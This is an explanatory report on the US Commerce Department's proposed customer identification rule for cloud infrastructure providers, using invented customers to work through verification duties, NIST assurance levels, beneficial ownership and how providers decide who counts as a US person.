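# Customer identification requirements proposed for US cloud infrastructure providers

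## What the proposed rule would require, and where it stands

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (the Department) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to identify their foreign customers. A provider would have to collect identifying information from those customers, check it, keep a record of the check, hold its foreign resellers to the same standard, and describe these procedures to the government each year. Banks already have similar know-your-customer duties.

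*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, on January 29, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls, proposed the rule. It would add a subpart D to part 7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule creates no obligations while it remains a proposal, and no final version is known as of December 2026.

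### What infrastructure as a service is

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. The provider owns and maintains the machines, while the customer controls the operating system, stored data and applications. Web-based email is not IaaS, because the supplier chooses and runs the program. Familiar IaaS examples are Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, the three named in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a press release from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group.

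The Department's definition is broad. It includes free trials, virtual private servers (slices of a shared physical machine) and "bare-metal" servers (physical machines dedicated to one customer). It applies whether the provider helps configure the system or only keeps it running. In the proposal's explanatory preamble, the Department adds content delivery networks (which store copies of a website's files), proxy services (which relay traffic) and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numeric one). It excludes domain name registration because a registrar supplies no computing resource.

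Those additions fit poorly with the definition, which requires that the customer be able to run software "that is not predefined". A customer of a lookup service ordinarily runs nothing on the supplier's machines. The preamble describes IaaS more broadly, as including every service in which the customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware the customer does not control. Read literally, that description would cover much ordinary online software, and some companies and groups had asked the Department in 2021 not to define IaaS that broadly. The Department invited comment on which products the definition should cover, so its outer limits are unsettled, though it clearly covers rented servers.

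### Why the government wants to know who rents them

Renting a server has required very little identification. Commenters told the Department in 2021 that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a payment method. An attacker abroad can rent a server on those terms, use it for an intrusion, abandon it and rent another. In *Executive Order 13984*, Trump (2021) gave as his main reason for acting that officials struggle to trace foreign attackers through legal process before the attackers move to replacement servers and destroy the evidence on the old ones.

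Resellers make the problem worse. Suppose a company outside the United States rents servers from an American provider and rents them to its own clients. Investigators who subpoena the provider get the reseller's name. Only the reseller dealt with the client, and it may not have kept records. Even if it kept them, an American subpoena may not reach it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two further reasons. When attackers keep switching servers, the government finds it harder to identify victims and help them defend their networks. A foreign attacker could also now rent a large computing cluster to train an AI model that assists or automates intrusions. Neither Trump's order nor the proposal's background section names a particular intrusion, so the argument they make is a general one that has to be tested on specific cases.

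The Department's stated purposes are to give law enforcement records it can request and to prevent foreign persons from using American servers for attacks. Records can help investigators even after an attacker has obtained a server, provided some of the information is genuine. Prevention works only if the identity check turns attackers away or makes the next server slow enough to obtain that they can't easily move on. Some of the rule's duties serve one purpose much better than the other.

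### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He relied on an emergency declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose, within 180 days, regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. The Secretary was to set minimum standards for verification, specify the records providers must keep, limit outsiders' access to those records and avoid unduly burdening providers.

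The 180-day deadline passed in July 2021. That September the Department published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to put questions to the public before drafting a rule, and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verification and record-keeping. Most also expected substantial costs, and some predicted that the rule would fail because capable attackers know how to get around identity checks. The Department reported this prediction in its summary of the comments but did not answer it there. It did let providers adapt their checks to their own risks, as commenters had asked, and agreed that a US provider's foreign subsidiaries should fall outside the rule.

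Exemptions divided the commenters more sharply. Many hoped that providers could avoid the compliance costs by adopting published security practices, while others thought that any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order. The Department sided with the first group, but would require a provider to apply in writing and show what it does to deter abuse. Section 1 of Trump's order includes a national identification number among the identity records that providers must keep, but the Department left it out because it considered checking such numbers unduly burdensome and unnecessary to establish identity.

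On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to add two requirements for providers. They would have to report when foreign persons use their servers to train certain large AI models, and ensure that their foreign resellers also verify customers. In January 2024, about two and a half years after the deadline in Trump's earlier order, the Department proposed one rule to carry out both orders. It took comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024.

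### The duties in outline

The proposed rule's main requirement is that each provider write a Customer Identification Program (CIP) that explains how it will collect identifying information from customers, verify the identities of foreign customers, store the information and notify customers about its disclosure. The Department would set the minimum contents of a CIP and leave the methods largely up to providers.

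Five duties follow from this:

- Collect identifying information. The provider would ask every applicant for enough to tell US persons from foreign ones. From a foreign customer it would obtain at least a name, an address, payment details, an email address, a telephone number and the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses the account. For a company, it would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the individuals who control it or hold a large share.
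- Verify it. The provider would check the information against documents, other sources or both, before it opens the account.
- Record it. The provider would keep the information, and a description of how it checked it, for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
- Bind foreign resellers. The provider could do business only with foreign resellers that run a CIP of their own to the same standard.
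- Certify to the Department. The provider would file a form that describes its CIP and attests that it complies, once at the start and then every year.

A provider collects a customer's name and address when it records them, but verifies them only when it compares them with something other than the customer's word. The Department believes that many providers already collect the items on its list. That may be true, but the 2021 comments don't support a claim that strong, since commenters described only an email address and a payment method as normal.

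Verification must enable the provider to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. This is a standard of care, so under this wording a provider deceived by a competent forgery would not necessarily have broken the rule. The procedures must also be risk-based, scaled to the provider's products, its ways of opening accounts, the information available to it and its customer base. For example, a firm that rents cheap virtual servers online to anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet would need stricter checks than one that sells only to large businesses under contracts negotiated in person, though both would have to meet the same minimum requirements.

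These requirements would apply to every US IaaS provider, meaning any US person that offers an IaaS product. An American company that only resells someone else's servers is also a provider, although it may, by agreement, adopt the CIP of the company whose servers it sells. The rule would cover an American company's foreign branches, which are part of the company, but not its foreign subsidiaries, which are not US providers. For example, an Ohio hosting company with customers in Frankfurt would have to identify them if it served them through a branch, but not if a separately incorporated German subsidiary served them from its own servers. However, if the subsidiary held an account with its parent and resold access to the parent's servers, it would appear to be a foreign reseller, and the identification duties would then extend to its customers.

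Under the proposed rule, the Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures", ordering providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a foreign jurisdiction or a foreign person with a record of using American servers maliciously. Providers would have to report to the Department when they know that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The Secretary could exempt a provider from the CIP duties if it has an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a set of procedures for detecting and responding to signs of abuse.

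### Which order supports which duty

The two executive orders have had different fates, so the source of each part matters.

| Part of the proposed rule | Provision behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying a provider's own foreign customers and keeping records | Order 13984, section 1(a) |
| Exemptions | Order 13984, section 1(c); for foreign resellers, also Order 14110, section 4.2(d) |
| Special measures | Order 13984, section 2 |
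| Making foreign resellers identify their customers | Order 14110, section 4.2(d) |
| Reports on AI training | Order 14110, section 4.2(c) |
| Yearly certification | No express provision in Order 13984; probably the general rulemaking power in its section 7(a) |

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which removed the presidential instructions behind the reseller duty and the AI reports. The White House reported the revocation to Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Order 13984 appears to remain in force. Trump issued it himself, whereas Order 14148 was his response to the previous administration's measures. A presidential message to the Congress that convened in January 2025, *House Document 119-13*, still lists Order 13984 among the orders that amended the cyber emergency.

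Revoking an executive order does not by itself withdraw a proposal published under it, and the Department might try to rest the reseller duty on Order 13984 instead of the revoked Order 14110. In section 1 of Order 13984, Trump required standards for verifying any foreign person who acts as a "lessee or sub-lessee" of the servers, and a reseller's client is naturally described as a sub-lessee. The proposed text's formal list of legal authorities also cites Order 13984 and omits Order 14110. However, in 2024 the Department used the sub-lessee phrase only to explain why American resellers count as providers, and it attributed the foreign-reseller duty to Order 14110, so it would need to make a new argument. Order 13984 provides weaker support for the AI reports, since it contains nothing about AI training.

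The requirement that providers identify their own customers needs no such change, and in principle neither do the penalties. Order 13984 does not specify penalties, and the Department proposed to apply those in IEEPA. Knowing violations could lead to criminal liability, while unintentional ones would more likely lead to civil liability.

### Status as of December 2026

The proposed rule appears to be dormant. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, still listed its stage in April 2026 as "processing consultation", unchanged since comments closed two years earlier. A search under the proposal's regulatory identifier, RIN 0694-AJ35, turns up neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal, though it could have missed one. The rule's status can be confirmed in the Federal Register, where either document would have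 to appear, and in the federal regulatory agenda, which lists the rules agencies are working on. The Department has since imposed customer checks through an export-control rule on overseas data centers, which took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

If the Department returns to the proposal, it will have to settle the legal basis of the reseller duty and answer the 2024 comments. CDT, for example, argued that the AI reports would force providers to reveal subscriber details that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy statute, forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process. The Department also expected to give providers up to a year after publication to comply, so a rule that became final in December 2026 could give them until December 2027.

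## An individual abroad opens an account

Lucía Ferreira, an invented customer, is a freelance developer in Montevideo, Uruguay. She wants a small virtual server to test a client's online shop, and she finds one for a few dollars a month at Lakeside Hosting, an invented American provider. Under section 7.302(d) of the proposed rule, Lakeside would have to obtain certain information from her and verify her identity before opening the account. This example follows the proposed text as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

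Lakeside would first determine whether Lucía is a US person. She is a Uruguayan citizen living in Uruguay and doesn't claim to be anything else, so she counts as a foreign customer and the whole minimum list applies to her.

### The minimum list

| What Lakeside would obtain | What it could show an investigator | How easily an impostor could fake it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full legal name | Whom to look for, and a term to search in other records | Very easily, since anyone can type a name |
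| Residential or business street address, and the places from which she will use the server | Which country's authorities to ask for help, and perhaps where she lives | Easily, by copying a real address from a map |
| Means and source of payment | The bank or payment company that has its own file on the payer | Less easily, because the payment has to go through, though stolen cards often work |
| Email address | The mail company, which may hold log-in records, and other accounts opened with the same address | Very easily, since a free mailbox takes minutes to set up |
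| Telephone number | The operator and, in countries where operators register their customers, the subscriber | Fairly easily, with a prepaid or rented number |
| IP addresses used to reach or run the account, with the date and time of each access | The network, and often the rough location, from which she worked | Easily, by relaying traffic through another machine, though one careless log-in can give the user away |

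The ratings in the table are a judgment, because the Department listed the items without weighing them. The stronger items are the ones that someone besides Lucía also has on record. If she types a false name, Lakeside's file contains only that name, but if she pays by card, a bank also has a file on the payer, which an investigator can request. Even false details are useful when an attacker reuses them. If someone opens twenty accounts under different names but pays for them all with one card, anyone able to search the records can link the accounts.

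Lakeside could not collect all the IP addresses in advance. The proposed text includes them in the information a provider must obtain "prior to opening an Account", but nobody can run a server before it exists. Presumably, Lakeside would record the address from which Lucía signs up and log the others as she works. The text ties this log to "ongoing verification" of her control over the account, so if someone began running her server from another continent, Lakeside might ask whether she was traveling or had lost her password. The date and time matter because internet companies reassign addresses among their subscribers, so an address without a time can lead to the wrong household.

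Lucía could hide her IP address behind a proxy service. The Department counts proxy services as IaaS, so an American proxy company would also have to identify her and log the IP addresses she connected from, but a foreign company running a proxy on its own machines would not.

The payment entry is a list of alternatives, from card and account numbers to cryptocurrency wallets. Lakeside could apparently satisfy it with the transaction identifier that its payment processor returns, without holding Lucía's card number. The address entry is stricter. A person without a street address could substitute only an American military post office box, which the identification rule for US banks also accepts. This would help almost no foreign customers, though some live where houses have no formal address.

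The list also lacks a date of birth, so Lakeside's file might not distinguish Lucía from another Lucía Ferreira in the same city. In its cost analysis, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that providers would probably compare customers with government lists of known malicious cyber actors, though Section 7.302 does not require this. Comparing names without birth dates would produce many false matches.

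### Why there is no national identification number

Lakeside would not have to ask for Lucía's Uruguayan identity number, because the Department considered checking such numbers unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

The first reason is easy to accept because governments issue numbers in many formats, and a small American hosting company may be unable to check with the Uruguayan authorities whether a number belongs to Lucía. An unchecked number would add little, since an impostor could invent one as easily as a name.

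The second reason depends on how Lakeside verifies her. If Lakeside inspects her passport, it will see the passport number, which may well end up in its records because it would have to keep a copy or description of any document it relied on. If Lakeside relies on a payment check instead, it may never see a government number, and its file will consist mostly of what Lucía typed into a form. The omission therefore weakens the record most when the check is weakest. Without the number, Lakeside would also find it harder to notice that a customer it had turned away had come back with a slightly different spelling of her name.

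The Department asked whether providers should be able to accept digital identification, and whether companies already have tools that could confirm the same facts while protecting the customer's privacy.

### Documents, other methods, or both

Lakeside would have to verify Lucía's identity through documents, non-documentary methods or both. Its CIP would have to specify which it uses, what happens when a customer can't produce the documents Lakeside asks for, and how Lakeside deals with customers it fails to verify at all.

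If Lakeside chose documents, its CIP would list the ones it accepts and describe how it decides whether they are valid. The proposed text names no acceptable documents and does not limit the choice to government documents or those with a photograph. If Lakeside asked for a picture of Lucía's passport and ran software to look for signs of tampering, it could establish that the passport is genuine but not that the person who sent it is Lucía, so a criminal with a stolen scan might pass. Lakeside could greatly reduce that risk by comparing the passport photograph with a live image of the applicant's face, but the rule would not require it to.

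If Lakeside chose non-documentary methods, the CIP would only have to describe them. The proposed text gives no examples, but companies already use several:

- Lakeside could send a code to Lucía's email address or telephone and ask her to type it back. This shows that she controls the mailbox or the telephone. It reveals nothing about her name.
- It could check her payment method. AWS, which is Amazon's cloud business, makes customers with an Indian address enter their card's security code, and some banks also demand a one-time password. AWS charges the card two rupees and then refunds them. The charge shows that the card works, and the password shows that the bank recognizes the person using it.
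- It could make a small deposit into her bank account and ask her how much arrived. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, accepts this as proof that a customer controls an account, provided the amount is hard to guess. A fixed charge of two rupees wouldn't qualify, since everyone knows the answer.
- It could compare her name and address with a database, such as the files of a credit bureau or telephone operator. This catches invented people. An impostor who has stolen a real person's details will match the database perfectly.

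Companies have also used databases to quiz customers about their past, for example about former addresses. NIST forbids that method for verifying identity.

The Department has not made clear how much weight it would give an email code or a card check. Its preamble gave email and payment verification as examples of specific methods and asked whether to require them for every prospective customer. That suggests the Department regards an email code as a form of verification, at least as one step among several. Lakeside would learn nothing new about Lucía's identity from an email code alone.

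### How much checking is enough

Whichever method Lakeside chose, it would have to reach a reasonable belief that it knows Lucía's true identity. Confirming that she has a working telephone would not by itself show who she is.

The procedures must also be risk-based, so what counts as reasonable varies. Two versions of Lucía's request show how the factors a provider must weigh could conflict.

In the first, she signs up for a free one-month trial of a single virtual server. She uses a web form and speaks to no one, and Lakeside learns little about her. One small server can't do much damage by itself and is far too weak to train a large AI model, so a light check looks reasonable. However, a free trial that anyone can open in minutes is close to ideal for an attacker who keeps switching servers. A provider whose trials attract people opening accounts by the dozen would have good reason to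 check trial customers carefully.

In the second version, she asks for forty bare-metal servers for six months. Forty dedicated machines could do far more harm, and it is odd for a freelancer to need them. But Lakeside would learn about her almost without asking, because its sales staff would talk to her, she would have to sign a contract, and a large transfer would come from an account that a bank had opened for someone. Lakeside could also check her passport, hold a video call and ask what the machines are for, at little cost compared with the value of the contract.

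Both requests fall under the rule, and both would require the minimum list and some form of verification. The list includes the means and source of payment, with no exception for customers who pay nothing, so Lakeside might have to demand a card from trial customers just to have something to record. The Department estimates that each account would take about 20 minutes of an employee's time, and a free trial brings in no revenue to cover that. Lakeside would therefore probably automate the check or stop offering trials to people abroad.

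The proposed text does not specify which of these two requests is riskier, or how much the checks on them should differ. A separate provision covers obtaining further information when the usual methods fail or raise doubts, but it applies only to accounts opened by entities. For an individual such as Lucía, Lakeside would decide whether to look harder based on its own assessment.

A good argument for this flexibility is that forgery improves quickly, so a list of approved checks can be out of date soon after an agency publishes it. When NIST revised its guidelines in 2025, it added protections against deepfakes and against injection, in which an attacker feeds false images into the checking software. A rule that fixed the accepted methods in early 2024 might have included neither.

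The argument against it is that two providers could treat Lucía very differently and both claim a reasonable belief. If Lakeside asks for her passport and a competitor asks only for a card and a telephone code, honest customers in a hurry would tend to choose the competitor, and so would attackers. Lakeside would lose business for being careful, unless the Department examined the competitor's CIP and found it too weak. The text gives the Department power to do that and includes a deadline for the competitor to fix the problem, but it doesn't specify in advance what the Department would consider too weak.

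### What NIST's levels would demand

NIST's SP 800-63 guidelines already provide a scale for grading the strength of identity checks. The Department did not adopt them, although NIST is one of its agencies, and only asked commenters whether referring to them would help providers meet the verification requirements. The revision in effect at the time dated from 2017. NIST replaced it in July 2025, after receiving nearly 6,000 public comments, so a final rule written now could refer to the new revision.

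NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior, depending on how carefully the issuer checked the person's identity and how well others can verify the evidence. Bank accounts and mobile phone accounts can count as fair, an American driver's license is strong, and an electronic passport is superior because the issuing government digitally signs the data on its chip. NIST also defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), with a category below them for services that don't need to identify their users.

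| Level | What NIST requires | What it would mean for Lucía |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No identity proofing | No evidence, and no link to a real person | She could give any name |
| IAL1 | One piece of evidence, fair or better, and a government identifier. The provider checks her main details against a reliable source and confirms that the evidence is hers | Lakeside confirms that a telephone account belongs to her, sends a code to that number, and checks her identity number |
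| IAL2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece. Online, the provider confirms that she owns every piece | Software reads the chip in her passport and compares her face with the portrait |
| IAL3 | The same evidence, presented on site to a trained agent, and a biometric sample that the provider keeps | She travels to an office or kiosk that Lakeside controls |

IAL1 would be harder for Lucía to meet than it looks. The telephone code counts only if Lakeside has first confirmed, with the operator or a service that can see its records, that the number belongs to her. Lakeside would also have to check her identity number against a reliable source. The guidelines give only American examples of such sources, including state motor vehicle departments and the Social Security Administration, and an American provider may find no equivalent for Uruguay. At IAL2, NIST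 lets the provider rely on the digital signature in a superior document instead of looking up the details. The higher level may therefore be more practical for a foreigner with an electronic passport. A foreigner without one could have difficulty with both levels, though NIST allows specially trained staff to resolve cases in which the records are missing.

NIST also says that IAL1 is meant to stop automated mass sign-ups, invented identities and the use of stolen personal details. IAL2 adds protection against basic forgery and stolen documents, and IAL3 against more advanced forgery. The government's complaint about attackers who keep replacing their servers is partly about volume and speed, which suggests that IAL1 or IAL2 would cause those attackers some trouble. One IAL2 method is a code that the provider sends by post to a confirmed address. NIST considers this a reasonable deterrent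 to high-volume attacks because the attacker has to wait. Lucía would have to wait too, probably longer than she is willing to for a cheap server. A foreign intelligence service that can obtain good documents, or pay a real person to open the account, is harder to stop, and even IAL3 may not be enough.

NIST requires a government identifier at every level and recommends collecting a date of birth, but the Department's minimum list includes neither. Lakeside could obtain everything on the list, run a check that the Department accepted, and still fall short of IAL1. If the Department made IAL1 or IAL2 the minimum, it would bring back a version of the number it rejected as too burdensome. A passport number would be enough, which is less demanding than asking for a national identity number from every country, but somebody would still have to check it. The Department didn't mention this conflict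 when it asked its question.

If a final rule referred to NIST's guidelines, it could apply them by product. For example, the Department could expect IAL1 for a single small server and IAL2 for large rentals, and let providers use any method that meets the level. That would keep most of the flexibility and set a minimum standard for "reasonable belief". It would also raise costs for small providers and exclude some honest customers whose documents American companies cannot easily check. NIST's levels apply only to individuals, so the Department would need another standard for companies.

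### What providers ask for now

AWS, one of the largest providers, asks for more than the email address and payment method that commenters described as normal in 2021. According to instructions that AWS had online in May 2026, a new customer goes through these steps:

1. She enters an email address and creates a password.
2. She chooses a personal or business account, enters her contact information and accepts the customer agreement.
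3. She adds a valid payment method and verifies her billing address.
4. She enters a telephone number and types in the code that AWS sends to it.
5. She chooses a support plan.

Customers in India may have to complete further verification, but the published steps mention no passport or identity card for anyone else. AWS may run other checks that it does not describe. The steps seem to have changed little since the Department published its proposal. In April 2024, the month comments closed, AWS already required a valid payment method and sent a code to the customer's telephone.

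According to the guide to its European cloud, AWS asks for the customer's full name, address and telephone number. With the email address and payment method, it collects five of the six items on the minimum list at sign-up. Any large provider can log the sixth, the IP addresses, itself. The Department's belief that many providers already collect this information looks sound for AWS, more so than the 2021 comments would suggest. AWS doesn't appear to ask where the customer will use the server.

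The step that AWS calls identity verification is a telephone code. It makes it somewhat harder for abusive customers to return. AWS warns that verification may fail if another account already uses the number, so a person who wants many accounts may need many numbers, which takes time and a little money. However, AWS's support staff can also activate an account by hand. Under NIST's standard, a code sent to a number that nobody has traced to a named subscriber proves only that someone has the telephone. Based on its published steps, AWS would fall into NIST's category of no identity proofing, because it does not ask most customers for a government identifier.

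If Lucía went to AWS instead of Lakeside, the proposed rule would hardly change what she has to type in, but it would change what AWS did with that information. AWS could argue that her bank had already identified her, so a card that passes the bank's own test supports a reasonable belief about who she is. The argument is strongest where the bank requires a one-time password and weak for a card bought with cash. The Department could accept it, accept it only for small accounts, or insist on a document. As the proposal stands, AWS would have to choose its method before learning the Department's view.

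## A company opens an account, and the provider must decide whether it is foreign

Lucía Ferreira never claimed to be American, so Lakeside Hosting could classify her at once. Companies usually take more work, because a company can be American on paper while the people behind it live elsewhere. For every applicant, Lakeside would have to answer two questions before opening the account:

1. Is the customer a US person?
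2. Are all of the customer's beneficial owners US persons?

The proposed rule covers the account unless both answers are yes. The second question matters mainly for organizations, since individuals don't have owners.

### Who is a US person

A customer can qualify as a US person by being a citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), an entity organized under US law, or a person located in the United States. Because location is enough, a foreign citizen who is in the country can qualify. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's client alert, likens this definition to the one in US export rules, so many technology companies will recognize it.

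| Applicant | Is the customer a US person? | Are all beneficial owners US persons? | Does the rule apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A US citizen living in Lisbon | Yes, by citizenship | Not relevant to an individual | No |
| A Korean student at a university in Ohio | Yes, while she is in the country | Not relevant to an individual | No, at least until she leaves |
| The Frankfurt branch of an Ohio company | Yes, because a branch is part of the company | Depends on who owns the Ohio company | Only if one of its beneficial owners is foreign |
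| The German subsidiary of the same company | No, because it is a separate company under German law | Makes no difference | Yes |
| A Delaware company that belongs to a woman in São Paulo | Yes, because it is organized under American law | No | Yes |

The student counts as a US person only because she is in the United States, and the proposed text sets no minimum stay. If Lucía spent a week with a client in Miami, she would be a US person that week. Read literally, the text would let Lakeside treat an account she opened from her hotel there as American.

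The German subsidiary comes under the rule even if every owner of its parent is American. The Ohio parent might try to avoid this by opening the account itself and letting the subsidiary use it, but the exemption covers only an account opened "for use by that U.S. person", and the subsidiary is not a U.S. person. The Department does not discuss account sharing within corporate groups, although it is common.

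Organizations can also be "located" in the United States, because the definition of a person includes entities. A Japanese company with an office in New York could argue that it is located in the country. The definition of an entity extends to any "group" or "subgroup", which seems to include an informal team of volunteers who write free software. Such a team is not organized under any country's law, and its members may live in several countries. Lakeside could not confidently classify it as US or foreign, and would probably ask one volunteer to open the account in her own name.

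### Who the beneficial owners are

A beneficial owner is an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. For example, Kestrel Maps, Inc., an invented Delaware company that sells digital maps to farmers, wants ten virtual servers from Lakeside. It has four shareholders and a director who runs the company but owns none of it.

| Person | Stake | Home | Beneficial owner? | US person? |
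| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana, a US citizen | 40 percent | Denver | Yes, by ownership | Yes |
| Omar, a US citizen | 30 percent | Lisbon | Yes, by ownership | Yes |
| Claire, a French citizen | 15 percent | Lyon | No | No, but it doesn't matter |
| Rohan, an Indian citizen | 15 percent | Pune | No | No, but it doesn't matter |
| Erik, a Norwegian citizen | None; he is the director | Oslo | Yes, by control | No |

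The rule covers Kestrel only because of Erik. If he moved to Denver and nothing else changed, the rule would no longer cover the account, because he would be located in the United States. Claire and Rohan together hold 30 percent, but each is below the threshold. If Rohan signed an agreement letting Claire vote his shares, she would arguably control 30 percent, which could put her over it.

The threshold applies to each person separately, which leaves room for evasion. Five foreigners with 20 percent each could own all of a Delaware company without any of them reaching it. If they hired an American to run the company, Lakeside might answer yes to both questions. Only the control test could still make any of them a beneficial owner, and the meaning of "substantial control" is unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on the term and offered no examples. It could cover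 only the person who runs the company, or also a founder who can veto decisions or a lender who can block them.

The uncertainty also affects ordinary organizations. A charity or a university has no shareholders, so only the control test can apply to it. The definition also makes no exception for publicly traded companies. If running a company counts as substantial control, a large American company whose chief executive is a British citizen living in London would come under the rule, even if all its shareholders were American.

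Once an account is covered, Lakeside would collect the required minimum information from each foreign beneficial owner, in Kestrel's case Erik, and verify that person's identity. The proposed text could also be read to require verifying Dana and Omar, because the verification duty refers to the "beneficial owners of the Account" without repeating the word "foreign". In the preamble, however, the Department describes the duty as covering only foreign owners. Because Kestrel is an entity, Lakeside would also ask about the people who sign for the company if doubts remained.

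### A holding company in between

Suppose Grace, an American in Denver, replaces Erik as director. Dana also moves her 40 percent of Kestrel into a new holding company, Front Range Holdings (also invented). She keeps 40 percent of Front Range and sells the other 60 percent to Farid, who is not American and lives in Dubai.

Front Range owns 40 percent of Kestrel, but it is not an individual, so it cannot be a beneficial owner. Lakeside has to decide whether Farid is one, and there are two common ways to do it.

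- It could multiply the stakes. Farid has 60 percent of a company that has 40 percent of Kestrel, and 0.60 × 40 = 24 percent. He falls just below the threshold.
- It could ask who controls the shares. With 60 percent of Front Range, Farid can presumably decide how it votes, so he controls its whole 40 percent of Kestrel and is a beneficial owner.

With multiplication, Dana's indirect share of Kestrel is 16 percent, so Dana would no longer count as a beneficial owner. The remaining beneficial owners, Omar and Grace, are both US persons, so the account would fall outside the rule. With the control method, the account would come under the rule.

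The proposed text gives no formula. Its words "owns or controls" favor the control method, but unlike the corresponding rule for American banks, it does not mention indirect ownership. The provision on AI training reports adds to the confusion by requiring providers to name a company's beneficial owners, "including the ultimate beneficial owner(s)", a term the proposal never defines. The extra words would be unnecessary if "beneficial owner" already meant the individual at the end of every chain. The drafters may not have settled how far up a chain a provider must look.

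Until they do, a cautious provider would calculate both figures and use the higher one. Lakeside would need ownership records for Front Range and any company above it in the ownership chain. Lakeside could confirm from a state register that Front Range exists, but such registers often don't list shareholders, so it would depend largely on what the companies chose to send.

### How much checking Americans would face

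Lakeside could ask applicants to tick a box saying that they are US persons, but that alone can't be enough, because attackers would tick it too. How much more Lakeside must do is unclear, because the proposal is inconsistent on this point.

The Department reasons in the preamble that providers would not have to verify the identity of US customers because Order 13984 deals with foreign attackers, but the proposed text is more demanding. Section 7.302(d)(1) requires "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of any customer or beneficial owner who claims to be a US person. A later paragraph exempts an account from the rule if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, using the same methods it uses for foreigners.

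The Department may have meant that Lakeside should check a customer's claim to be American and then stop, without collecting the rest of the minimum list or keeping records for two years. Lakeside would still have to establish identity to confirm citizenship, because Dana's passport, like Lucía's, would show the citizenship of the person it describes but not that the applicant is that person. Lakeside could get some idea of a customer's location without establishing identity, by comparing an IP address with a card's billing address.

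The distinction weakens one argument in the comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024). The Center reviewed the documents that US employers accept as proof of the right to work and concluded that very few can prove US person status. It listed only a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate, which does not prove identity. It excluded driver's licenses because foreign visitors can get them. But its summary of the definition covers only citizens and permanent residents, while the proposed text also treats a foreign visitor as a US person while she is in the country. An Ohio driver's license would therefore be some evidence of status, though weak, since she may have left.

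Other commenters objected that the rule would in practice burden every American customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small and medium-sized businesses, argued that a provider can be confident a customer is not foreign only if it verifies everyone. The Department offers no safe harbor, a set of steps that would protect a provider from penalties if followed, so the coalition expected well-funded providers to collect too much information as a precaution and poorer ones to operate under constant legal uncertainty. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer group, likewise warned that providers would have to keep names, card numbers and other details of any potential customer.

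CCIA, a trade association whose members include major cloud providers, raises this as a legal objection in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*. It argues that IEEPA covers only transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so the Department would exceed the power Congress gave it by making providers examine and record purely American transactions to find the foreign ones. The Department could reply that providers have to ask about status before they can tell which transactions are foreign, and that the rule stops applying to an account once the provider determines it is American. That reply would be more convincing if the check were brief and providers did not have to keep the evidence.

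The Center for Democracy & Technology expects providers to keep copies of the documents Americans submit to prove their status, in case of a Department audit. It says this would create a risk for journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad. It asked the Department to specify what evidence is acceptable and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after confirming a customer's status.

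The Department has not answered these comments, but the proposal partly addresses them. It exempts American accounts. The Department also asked whether its minimum list of information would let providers distinguish foreign customers from others, and whether it should require secure deletion of data for accounts that only US persons open, own and can access. The same passage describes the list as applying to all prospective customers, but the proposed rule text requires the information only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A final rule would also have to settle what evidence Lakeside should keep in case the Department later asks why it treated an account as American.

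The critics are right that every customer would face some checking. The burden depends on what counts as reasonable due diligence. If Dana, in Denver, rents one server for herself, it might be enough that her card, telephone number and IP address match. She would hardly notice, since large providers already collect all three. Omar's connection from Lisbon would look foreign, so he would probably have to send his passport. The traveling journalists and business people in the privacy objection are often in his position. He might also have to send his passport as a beneficial owner of Kestrel, even though he never uses its servers.

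The whole program can be only as strong as its check on people who claim to be American. If Lakeside wanted documents from foreigners but only a matching card and address from Americans, an attacker abroad could avoid the document requirement by claiming to be American, using a stolen American card and a proxy in Ohio. Verifying all prospective customers, which the 2021 commenters generally supported, would remove the need to sort them first, but it would put the full burden on Americans too and go beyond what Order 13984 calls for.

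### When an American account becomes foreign

In the simpler version of Kestrel, Dana, Omar, Claire and Rohan own their shares directly and Grace runs the company. Its beneficial owners are Dana, Omar and Grace, all US persons, so Lakeside treats the account as outside the rule.

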